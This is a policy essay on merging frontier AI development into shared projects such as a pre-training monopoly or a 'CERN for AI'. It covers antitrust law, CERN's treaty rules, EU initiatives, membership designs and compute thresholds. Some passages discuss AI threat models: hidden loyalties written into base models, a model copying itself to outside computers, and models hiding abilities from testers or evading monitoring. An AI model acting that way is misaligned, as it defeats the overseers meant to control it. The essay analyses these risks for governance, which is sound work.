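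The bar would probably work fairly well against ordinary commercial expansion. Sales, advertising and lobbying show up in accounts, and the companies would quickly complain if their supplier became a competitor. A rule that every company gets each base model on the same day and at the same price would also make favouritism easier to spot.

Secret internal use is much harder to stop. The proposal lets the project build AI agents for AI research because it needs them for its own work. Without selling anything, a director could tell the same agents to plan a cyberattack or write hidden loyalties into the next base model. Auditors could compare the project's chip use with its approved experiments, but a small diversion would be hard to find. If the project had a million chips, 1 per cent would be 10,000, as many as the Alps supercomputer has.

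The government that licenses the project could also repeal the bar. By then the companies would have spent years without pre-training a model, and might lack the chips and staff to start again. The project would become a full monopoly almost immediately. A designer could guard against this by requiring several governments to consent to any change, which would make the project close to a coalition project.

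It also matters whether the companies receive the model's weights or only use the model on the project's servers. Companies that have the weights can inspect them for hidden loyalties and keep working if the project cuts off access, but thieves then have at least six more places to attack. If the weights stay on the project's servers, theft is harder, but the project can watch or disconnect any customer. The companies would also see little more than inputs and outputs, and auditors with only that access have failed to detect even simple hidden loyalties. An intermediate arrangement would let the companies' specialists examine the weights inside the project's secure site without taking a copy away.

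The boundary between pre-training and later training may not last either. Developers now get much of a model's ability from the later stages, so companies forbidden to enlarge pre-training could race to expand those stages instead. The law could cap later training too, but each extra restriction would leave companies less room to compete. I would set the boundary by a model's measured capabilities as well as its compute, and require a company to return a model for testing once the company's additions made it much more capable.

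Taylor and Tan want to share base models for a different reason. They propose an "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker that European governments built up in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. An international public-private laboratory would pre-train a family of models and publish the weights. National laboratories and companies could then shift as much as 70 per cent of their pre-training money to later training and applications. Publishing the weights would stop the laboratory from withholding its models, but nobody could recall a dangerous model after its release. Publishing may suit countries trying to catch up, but it is a poor choice for the most capable model in the world.

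### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, but they weigh the harms of most other kinds of cooperation against the benefits. A joint study of how to secure model weights should therefore be fairly safe legally, while an agreement to train more slowly is riskier because it looks a lot like a restriction on output.

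This may explain why the companies seem to disagree about whether they need an exemption. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. He compared the work with safety cooperation between airlines. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require a waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers then quoted both men in a suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the four companies agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies on public statements, and a court may well find no agreement in them, but the case gives any company's lawyers a reason to advise silence.

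AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, but American officials have shown little sympathy (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics outside government agree, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

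The critics have a point, even if the companies are sincere. From outside, a safety pact could look much like a cartel, because both could lead to fewer new models and less room for newcomers. Competition law is also one of the few existing checks on companies that might otherwise divide control of AI among themselves, and a broad exemption from it would reduce racing by weakening that check.

A narrower exemption would have far fewer drawbacks. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that supporters tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. Some cooperation can start without an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer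 Evan Miller argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and it limits damages for ventures that notify the government.

A designer can begin with research, testing and alerts under existing American law, provided the companies keep prices and product plans out of the meetings. A compute pool needs similar barriers, since its operator might otherwise learn what each member is training. Limits on the pace of development should come from a legislature or regulator, because a company that obeys a public rule does not have to make a pact with its rivals. The Pre-Training Project would need its own statute. International versions must also satisfy other countries' laws, including the EU's ban on restrictive agreements, which exempts some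 cooperation that benefits consumers.

### Brundage's route to a full merger

Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a way to move from partial to full consolidation. He calls the result a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that many European countries fund together. A small coalition of companies and countries would grow as it passed through four stages, and could pilot later stages early.

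The coalition would first develop secure chips and data centres. Brundage observes that the largest AI data centres are insecure and that the secure ones are small. Companies would like better security, but each has little bargaining power with chipmakers while demand for chips is so high. Governments could push for better security, and several companies could share a site's guards and power supply while keeping separate chips. The coalition would also try dividing its algorithmic secrets among teams, so that one leaker could not reveal them all. This stage succeeds when nobody can remove the model weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people.

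Next, the members would pool safety research. Their staff would attack each other's models to find weaknesses, outside scientists would study the most capable systems under secure conditions, and large numbers of AI systems would do research under supervision. The members would also agree on a common plan for building more capable models, and the public would discuss how much risk to accept. Brundage gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as an example of a limit people might debate.

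The coalition would only then combine compute, engineers and algorithmic secrets to build AI well beyond human level. Brundage calls this the most dangerous stage. He expects progress to speed up because each company knows things the others don't, and because chips used for safety research would become available for training. In the last stage, the coalition would distribute the benefits, partly through weaker versions of its models.

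The order makes sense because if the members pooled their best methods before securing them, one theft would give an outsider everyone's work. Security and safety research are also useful even if the merger never happens, so a government can support the first half of the plan without committing to the second.

Brundage suggests that one company start by pledging 1 per cent of its compute, a second match it, the first raise its pledge to 3 per cent, and so on. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only when enough others have joined. These measures protect a company from giving up its position while its rivals hold back.

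But small steps also make it easy to miss the point at which the arrangement becomes a monopoly. If each round tripled the pledges, they would rise from 1 per cent to 3, 9, 27 and 81, passing half of the members' compute in the fifth round. Brundage wants to spread decisions widely even where capabilities are concentrated, but his plan sets no date by which this shared decision-making must be in place. It should be in place before the third stage begins. Until then, a member can leave with its own chips, staff and methods, and the threat of leaving gives it some protection. Once the members have pooled most of these, a country or company that objects to the project's leadership may have little left to withdraw.

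## Using CERN as the model

Other people have used the name "CERN for AI" for plans quite different from Brundage's. CERN is an appealing model. Less than ten years after the Second World War, twelve European states, some of them recent enemies, agreed to build particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone, and the laboratory they founded near Geneva is still running. But a stolen AI model could be used to attack a power grid, and CERN's particle collisions can't be stolen or used that way, so a designer should examine each of CERN's rules before copying it.

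### CERN's constitution and record

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), still governs the laboratory. According to the conference record on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website, twelve states took part: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia.

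Each member has one vote in the governing Council. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members voting, and the budget needs two thirds of those voting. Appointing or dismissing a Director-General, who runs the laboratory, takes two thirds of all members. With twelve members, dismissal takes eight votes, so any five members could keep a director in office.

Members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years, though the Council may cap any one state's share. Each member has one vote, however much it pays, but normally loses that vote if it owes more than two years' contributions.

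Under Article II, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. Member states must help scientists and information move between countries, but none has to share information if it thinks that would harm its security.

Every member must accept a change to the Convention in writing. Leaving is easier. The founders could not give notice until 1961, when the Convention had been in force for seven years. Since then, a member that gives notice can leave at the end of the following financial year, which is 12 to 24 months later, unless the Council has set a longer minimum for a particular programme.

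In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, Kowarski traces the idea for CERN to a message that the French physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. UNESCO backed regional laboratories the next year, and an interim agreement followed in February 1952. The Convention came into force in September 1954, four years and nine months after the Lausanne conference, and the first accelerator started up in 1957. CERN still plans decades ahead. According to Swissinfo's *At CERN, AI will drive future discoveries*, it wants its next big collider to replace the present one in the 2040s.

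Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* gives a less idealistic account of CERN's founding. The American physicist Isidor Rabi drafted the UNESCO resolution, and Seifert writes that the United States supported it partly because a laboratory without test reactors would bring in West Germany and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. These motives are uncertain, since Seifert calls the account a patchwork of inferences. But the Convention does confine CERN to high-energy particles and closely related research. The founders pooled a very expensive part of nuclear science that was of little use to an army, whereas a joint frontier AI laboratory would pool the dangerous part of AI research.

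### What carries over to frontier AI

| Feature | At CERN | In a frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing | Members pay by national income | Works equally well, but the bill is much larger |
| Independent staff | Staff take no orders from governments | Worth copying, though a promise cannot reveal an engineer who secretly breaks it |
| Commercial value | Discoveries have few immediate buyers | A model can earn money at once, so members must agree who may sell it |
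| Secrecy | The laboratory publishes its results | It can publish safety findings but not the weights of a dangerous model |
| Military use | The treaty bans military work | The same model can serve a hospital or an army |
| Rivals outside | Losing a race costs CERN a discovery | Losing might put the members in the winner's power |
| Speed | Nearly five years from proposal to treaty | The leading companies would be several generations further on |

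At CERN, the duty to publish also helps to enforce the ban on military work. A secret weapons programme would need people and machine time, and scientists from other countries would notice that no results came out of it. A frontier AI project has to keep its weights and best methods secret, which removes this check. The equipment's appearance wouldn't reveal military work either, because a data centre used to plan a cyberattack looks the same from outside as one used to fold proteins. A ban on military work would therefore need overseers who can see what the chips are doing.

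CERN's equal votes would also be hard to transfer, because they let seven of twelve members outvote the five that pay the most. Big countries will tolerate that for particle physics, but the United States would hardly accept it for frontier AI, and MacAskill's plan gives the US 52 per cent of the votes. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, weighted votes by investment instead. CERN's founders also took money into account in one rule, which let the treaty take effect only after seven states had ratified it and those states covered at least 75 per cent of the contributions.

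### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label "CERN for AI". The label covers at least four kinds of institution, which have very different effects on the risks of rogue AI and power grabs.

| Meaning | Effect on rogue AI | Effect on power grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A public counterweight to the companies | Small, unless the leading companies adopt its safety methods | States gain a supplier that no foreign company can cut off |
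| An international institute that tests models | It may find a dangerous model, but needs legal authority to stop one | Its testers may discover hidden loyalties |
| European computing capacity | Small, and negative if it adds another racer | Europe depends less on foreign data centres |
| A joint frontier laboratory | It can halt its own models, which may be the most capable | It creates something worth seizing |

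Because these proposals share a label, it is easy to support one while imagining another. BlueDot Impact's *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* criticises some proposals for not making clear whether they are meant to promote safety or capabilities. Chatham House describes a coalition for research into safer AI, while the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, whose plan appears in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, wants to centralise the training of frontier models. A government could sign up expecting to fund safety research and end up funding frontier training instead.

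According to the EU Science Diplomacy Alliance's *How to lobby for large international science projects*, some scientists called the CERN label "misleading" because today's politics are so unlike those of the early 1950s and because AI research does not need all its computers in one place. The second objection holds for many small experiments. But the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, which favors keeping them close together, and a project with secrets to protect has another reason to use few sites.

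### The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

In early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Building CERN for AI*, the most detailed European plan. The institution it proposes would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, then use the resulting methods to build large models. It would not advance the frontier at first, but might later.

The budget of €30–35 billion over three years comes from *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the same think tank, the International Center for Future Generations. About €25 billion would go on data centres. The blueprint puts the cost of buying and connecting some 5,000 leading Nvidia chips at €400 million, or €80,000 each, so €25 billion would have bought about 310,000. That was a lot of compute when OpenAI was building clusters of over 100,000 chips, but Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure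 in 2025. AI chips also last about four years on average, so members would soon face another large bill.

Research would follow two tracks. On one, staff would work together at a central site. On the other, programme directors would get money and wide freedom to assemble teams at universities and companies across Europe, as at DARPA, the American defence research agency. Each director would have to defend their plan during a three-month trial, and programmes would last five to seven years. The leadership would assign every programme to a lower or upper security tier, and upper-tier work, such as research that could help hackers, would almost always stay in-house. At least a quarter of compute and staff spending would go to basic research on understanding AI systems and making them reliable.

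The two tracks let many countries host research without holding the most sensitive work, which solves a political problem. But they depend on someone sorting each programme correctly at the start. A harmless-looking project on reasoning could produce a much more capable model halfway through, after six universities already have the method. Each programme's tier would need regular review, with a rule for moving work into the restricted track.

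The institution would also release its models in stages. It would publish the weights at first, then license them to qualified companies once models became too risky to publish. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own servers and sell access to them. The Centre for Future Generations expects these sales to bring in money that members could share.

Politicians from the member countries would sit on the governing board and set strategy. They would leave daily decisions to the leadership, because the think tank fears that they would otherwise steer money to companies at home. Private companies could advise but not govern. Two independent expert boards would report to the politicians, one on whether the institution was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling and deployment. A "Responsible Governance Plan" would list in advance which new checks apply once models reach certain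 capabilities.

The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area states, along with trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to upper-tier models. Partial members would pay less and see only lower-security work. Strategic decisions could require supermajorities of both the full members and the founders. Members could suspend or expel a state that shared technology without permission.

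The blueprint departs furthest from CERN in its legal form. The think tank asked the non-profit The Good Lobby to compare six existing models, including CERN itself. The Good Lobby preferred a Joint Undertaking, a research body that the EU can create with states and companies under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). EuroHPC, the supercomputing body, has this form and began work 10 months after the Commission proposed it. CERN's treaty took nearly six times as long to come into force. However, EuroHPC missed its recruitment target and had only 36 employees by the end of 2023.

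A Joint Undertaking gives up some of CERN's protection in return for speed. A single member can block any amendment to CERN's Convention. EU ministers can amend a Joint Undertaking's founding regulation by qualified majority, and the UK, Switzerland and Canada have no vote on such changes. In 2024 the ministers amended EuroHPC's regulation to add AI to its work. That change was sensible, but ministers could use the same procedure to remove a safeguard.

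### What the EU has done since

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took up the name in February 2025. The Commission has since described its AI gigafactories and a set of research grants as akin to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, reject this. They lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, and credit CERN's success to six features:

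- a treaty between governments
- public funding and independence from industry, any one state and the Commission
- a scientist and a political delegate from each member on the Council
- stable money for decades
- one main site
- researchers who take what they learn back home

The gigafactories have almost none of these features. Owning chips together doesn't create a common research plan. Hoos and Irgens would presumably also reject the Centre for Future Generations blueprint, since it relies on EU law and private money. They slightly overstate the purity of CERN's funding, because the Convention allows a director to accept gifts that carry no conditions contrary to CERN's purposes.

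RAISE, short for Resource for AI Science in Europe, could have been closer to the CERN model. The think tank's *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* urged the Commission to make it an independent research hub with its own teams. Instead, the Commission launched RAISE in October 2026 as a scheme for pledges. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and others promised contributions in kind, which can include computing time, software and access to models. Scientists may find these very useful, but the donors own the tools, and RAISE gives European governments no control over how anyone builds them.

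France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch a more ambitious project, the Frontier AI Initiative, in early 2026. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* called it the world's best-funded non-profit AI effort. In a related competition, the Commission offered to fund one project to train a frontier model. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced in June that the winning group, led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages.

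The newest plan, and the closest to a CERN for AI, is a joint laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to create the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture with over €1 billion in initial funding, to open in the second quarter of 2027. That is about 3 per cent of the funding the blueprint asked for. The laboratory may also have little time. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) quotes an EU envoy whose deadline runs from November 2026. If the envoy is right, the laboratory will have between five and fourteen months after it opens to help Europe catch up.

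More money may follow. On 25 November, CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reported a much larger plan, worth €50 billion, though it covers two technologies and many recipients. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) found that the EU spreads AI spending over several budget lines and has no consistent method of labelling it, so outsiders will struggle to check how much reaches frontier AI. A week before the €50 billion plan, European founders and scientists had asked the Commission for a dedicated AI budget, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).

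### Should inspectors come first?

In 2026 some AI safety campaigners argued that a CERN for AI is a distraction. They believe that catastrophe could be a few years away or less, and that the world needs enforcement more than research. The only version with much political support is a European laboratory, which would probably build models two or three generations behind the leaders and give them no reason to slow down. To make a difference, the project would have to combine a pause with a merger of all the leading companies, and the campaigners think the companies' chief executives would never agree to that. They would rather have governments ban the most dangerous kinds of AI development now, then set up an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

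The objection to a catch-up laboratory is probably right. At worst, the laboratory would add another competitor to the AI race, and at best, the leaders would ignore it. The argument that rules should come before the institution is weaker. The example given is nuclear arms control, but the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The early agency built up staff and methods that the treaty later relied on.

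Inspection also has limits. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, argues from the Iranian case that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Inspectors can report that a country is hiding chips, but other governments still have to decide what to do about it. Belfield would therefore create two institutions. The inspection agency would be backed by import controls, so that only countries that accept verifiable limits could buy large numbers of chips. The joint laboratory would do the frontier training. Pairing them makes sense because a country is more likely to give up its own frontier programme if it gets a share in a common one.

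A modest laboratory could still help the inspectors by building their tools. The Centre for Future Generations wants European researchers to develop chips that report their location and monitor their own use without exposing private data. This work doesn't require the world's best model or €30 billion, and it wouldn't add a competitor. It is also a form of verification, which Bucknall and colleagues think is one of the easiest areas for rivals to cooperate on. The European Future AI Lab could do this work from its first day, but its announced purpose is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, which suggests it will try to catch up with them instead.

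### CERN's rules in an emergency

Suppose the staff of a CERN-style AI laboratory discover that their newest model is copying itself to outside computers. The Director-General, as chief executive, could order the laboratory's own machines shut down that day. CERN's Council needs to meet only once a year, so the founders would have to add an emergency procedure. But if the laboratory had followed CERN's duty to publish, the weights would already be on thousands of computers outside anyone's control. The blueprint has the same problem with its early models and, to some extent, with the ones it licenses. A licence that lets a company hold the weights should at least require secured servers and an agreed way to shut them down.

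A halt would also cover only the project's own models. If a European laboratory halted all its models, the leading American and Chinese systems would keep running.

CERN's rules guard better against a power grab than against rogue AI. The largest funder can't take over the Council because each member state has one vote, and a majority can't rewrite the treaty because amendments require unanimity. The laboratory also has agreements with its host states, Switzerland and France, although neither would gain much from seizing an accelerator. Nobody has tested these rules at an institution that controlled something worth seizing.

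The CERN model's checks are weakest against the director. Dismissal takes eight of twelve votes, so a director who had won over five governments could not be removed, and one with secret access to a frontier model could do a lot between meetings. The blueprint adds expert boards and the Responsible Governance Plan, but the politicians' board approves that plan and could presumably relax it under pressure. A safer version would write the triggers for new checks into the founding law and let a small number of members suspend a director for a few weeks while the rest investigate.

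Members could start with a Joint Undertaking and adopt a treaty later. They could open the Joint Undertaking quickly for safety research and verification, and its founding regulation could forbid frontier training until a treaty on the CERN model is in force. The CERN Convention came into force about fifteen months after it opened for signature, so treaty negotiations would need to begin well before anyone wanted to start the first large training run.

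## Choosing the members and what outsiders may build

The founders of a merged AI project must decide who belongs and whether anyone else may train frontier models. CERN's founders didn't face the second question, because an accelerator abroad threatened nobody, but any outsider training a frontier model could lose control of it or pressure the project to hurry. The two decisions are linked because a ban works only if it binds nearly every country with enough chips, and those countries will want something in return, most obviously membership.

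### Four designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of compute. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Cloud companies would enforce the limit, since they already track the size of their customers' jobs, and members would withhold advanced chips from countries that refused to sign or broke the rules. Inside MAGIC, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Every country could join, but only vetted researchers would see the most advanced work.

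MacAskill's plan starts with nine founding countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other governments and companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy shares and join later, but the companies would have no votes. Under the draft treaty that Forethought published, members may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only if the project approves and can verify that the model will not gain the ability to automate much of AI research.

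Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines four institutions:

- national regulation of frontier AI
- an International AI Agency, which would check that countries apply such rules
- a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which would train frontier models

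The chips agreement would begin with a registry of advanced chips, which at first would need reports from only six companies. It would then add random audits and, last, limits on chip sales to countries outside the agency. Private companies could still legally train frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, which would pass them on when it bought the next generation. This would work much like a ban on private frontier training, without requiring a legal definition of a frontier model.

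*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership that would exclude the United States and China and claim no monopoly. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and some compute but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. These countries fear that an American or Chinese supplier could cut them off or give them weaker models. They would pool their compute, researchers and expert-labelled data at a few core sites. The partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be worth having, because even a near-frontier model would give its members an alternative supplier and more weight in negotiations.

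### What the choice of members changes

| Design | Speed | Legitimacy | Racing with China | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Slow, because the ban needs most of the world | Highest, if most states join | Ends if China signs and complies | Many member states, but no outside developer |
| MacAskill's club | Faster, with nine founders | Narrow at first | Continues unless China accepts a junior place | Eight founders besides the US, all close to it |
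| Belfield's partnership | Gradual, over several generations of chips | Several democracies, but the US decides | Depends on keeping China behind | Allies can object or leave, and an agency inspects |
| Bridge-power partnership | Needs no American vote, but does need American chips | Strong among members, with no authority over others | Adds a competitor | Adds a developer that neither superpower controls |

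Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most frontier development, but they don't say how to win political support for them. MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a coalition before bargaining with the United States. Belfield's partnership would form too late to order the current generation of chips, so it would commit to buying the next generation and use those chips for a pilot model. Larger models would follow every one to two years, and the companies' own projects would join only later. If developers automate AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, the partnership might not yet have its first chips.

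MacAskill concedes that nine founders are unrepresentative and that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's people, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven properties and ranks the allied project first on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgements, and the one on misuse looks generous. Belfield thinks the US government is more likely to notify or consult its allies than to give them votes.

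The allies could still leave, and early on that threat would give them leverage because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. They would have much less leverage once the chips were in American data centres. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could hardly use the threat at all, since they rely on the United States for their defence. Because of this dependence, MacAskill's nine founding members would provide fewer than nine independent checks. A project that included Brazil or India would be slower to reach agreement, but it would be harder for one government to pressure all its members at once.

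The two American-led plans treat Taiwan and China in opposite ways. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, even though it makes most of the best chips, so that China is more likely to join as an ordinary member. Belfield includes Taiwan and excludes China because he thinks a joint project with China would carry too high a risk of espionage. Belfield's partnership would still try to reassure China. It would have to tell its own members when a training run was starting and how much compute it would use, and it could share some of that information with China. Having several governments involved would also make it harder for a leader to plan a surprise attack in secret.

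China may not find that reassuring if the same governments are also restricting its supply of chips. MAGIC could be a compromise, because a country could take part in the ban and its inspections without seeing the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore. But China would still be giving up its own frontier developers for a share in a laboratory whose best work it might not see. It would probably ask for inspectors on the site.

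### The exempt project

A moratorium that exempts one project still allows that project to build the dangerous technology. If nobody knows how to control a very capable model, an international team can lose control of it just as a company can. The team would also have more chips than any company, and no other developer would have a comparable model to help contain its mistake.

Defenders of the exemption answer that a monopoly can stop without being overtaken by a rival. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal for MAGIC, argues that a global cap on compute would free the project from the race and let it study how to control powerful systems. Having only one developer also reduces the number of projects that could lose control. In the earlier illustration of five developers, each with a 2 per cent chance a year of losing control, a ban that left only one project would reduce the overall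 risk unless that project was nearly five times as likely to lose control as each developer it replaced.

MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen, to gain a big enough lead to slow down later. Brundage also expects pooled chips and secrets to speed up progress. These arguments suit MAGIC better, because its researchers have to stop unless they can show that a model is safe. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit they have little evidence that provably safe designs will work. After several years without results, members that had given up their own programmes would want to relax the standard.

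The ban should therefore apply to the project too. A separate body would exempt one training run at a time, after reviewing the safety results from the previous run. Belfield's agency could do this, since it would already inspect the partnership. This would answer much of the objection about rogue AI, but only part of the worry about power grabs, because the project would still have no rivals.

### Where to draw the line

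A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic trained them with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that this total includes later training as well as pre-training.

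Given the word "most", Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them, which is still under a third of MacAskill's limit. Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic postponed to January will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. A run of that size would need approval.

The limit also has to fall as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

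*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. The central estimates are Δ*b* = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, which give a factor of about 6. To cover the same capability after *t* years, a limit that starts at 10²⁷ must fall to 10²⁷/6ᵗ.

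| Yearly efficiency gain | Limit after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 9 times (models with the best algorithms) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 times (highest estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²¹ |

The range is wide because it rests on only three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave very different values of *k*. If the limit fell ninefold each year, it would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ after two years, less than half the central figure. The limit might instead need to fall more slowly than the table shows. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so small runs may not catch up as quickly.

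MacAskill's draft lets the project change the limit, and Hausenloy and colleagues also planned to lower theirs. But each reduction gives inspectors far more to watch. At the chip speed assumed earlier for JUPITER, a 100-day run at the limit would take about 290,000 chips at the start and 48,000 after one year. After two years it would take 8,000, which is fewer than the Swiss supercomputer Alps has. After three years the limit would be lower than the compute that trained Apertus, so the ban would also cover a harmless public model.

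Anthropic changed its advice to regulators in June and now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs of training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

### What a ban would have to measure

| Measure | What it can catch | How a developer could get round it |
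|---|---|---|
| Compute in one training run | Large runs, before they start | Use better algorithms or split the work |
| Performance after pre-training | Strong base models, however little compute they used | Improve the model in later training |
| Abilities of the finished model | Dangerous models of any size | Hide abilities from the testers |
| All compute spent on improving AI | Experiments and later training | Mislabel the work or use unlisted chips |
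| AI's contribution to AI research | Fast progress without larger runs | Withhold the evidence that assessors need |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital gives the example of GPT-4.5, which had a better loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's own capability index (137 to 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

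Developers could also game a limit on loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. If pre-training loss were limited, developers would also turn to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

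Kaplan would add tests of the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two come late because the developer must finish training the model first. A ban would need tests at several points during training and inspectors with the power to stop the run.

Auditing all of a developer's compute would make it harder to hide work by splitting it into small runs. Under the scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), companies log every job with its owner, chips, data and purpose. They publish how much compute they used to make AI more capable, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks the figures. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For a developer with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about seven weeks.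 The audit could therefore enforce a general slowdown but could not rule out a single secret model.

The inspectors would also need better access than companies now give. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. A treaty could let inspectors from several countries see such evidence in confidence. It could not yet replace inspectors with checks built into the chips, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that chip-based metering and proofs of compliance are not ready.

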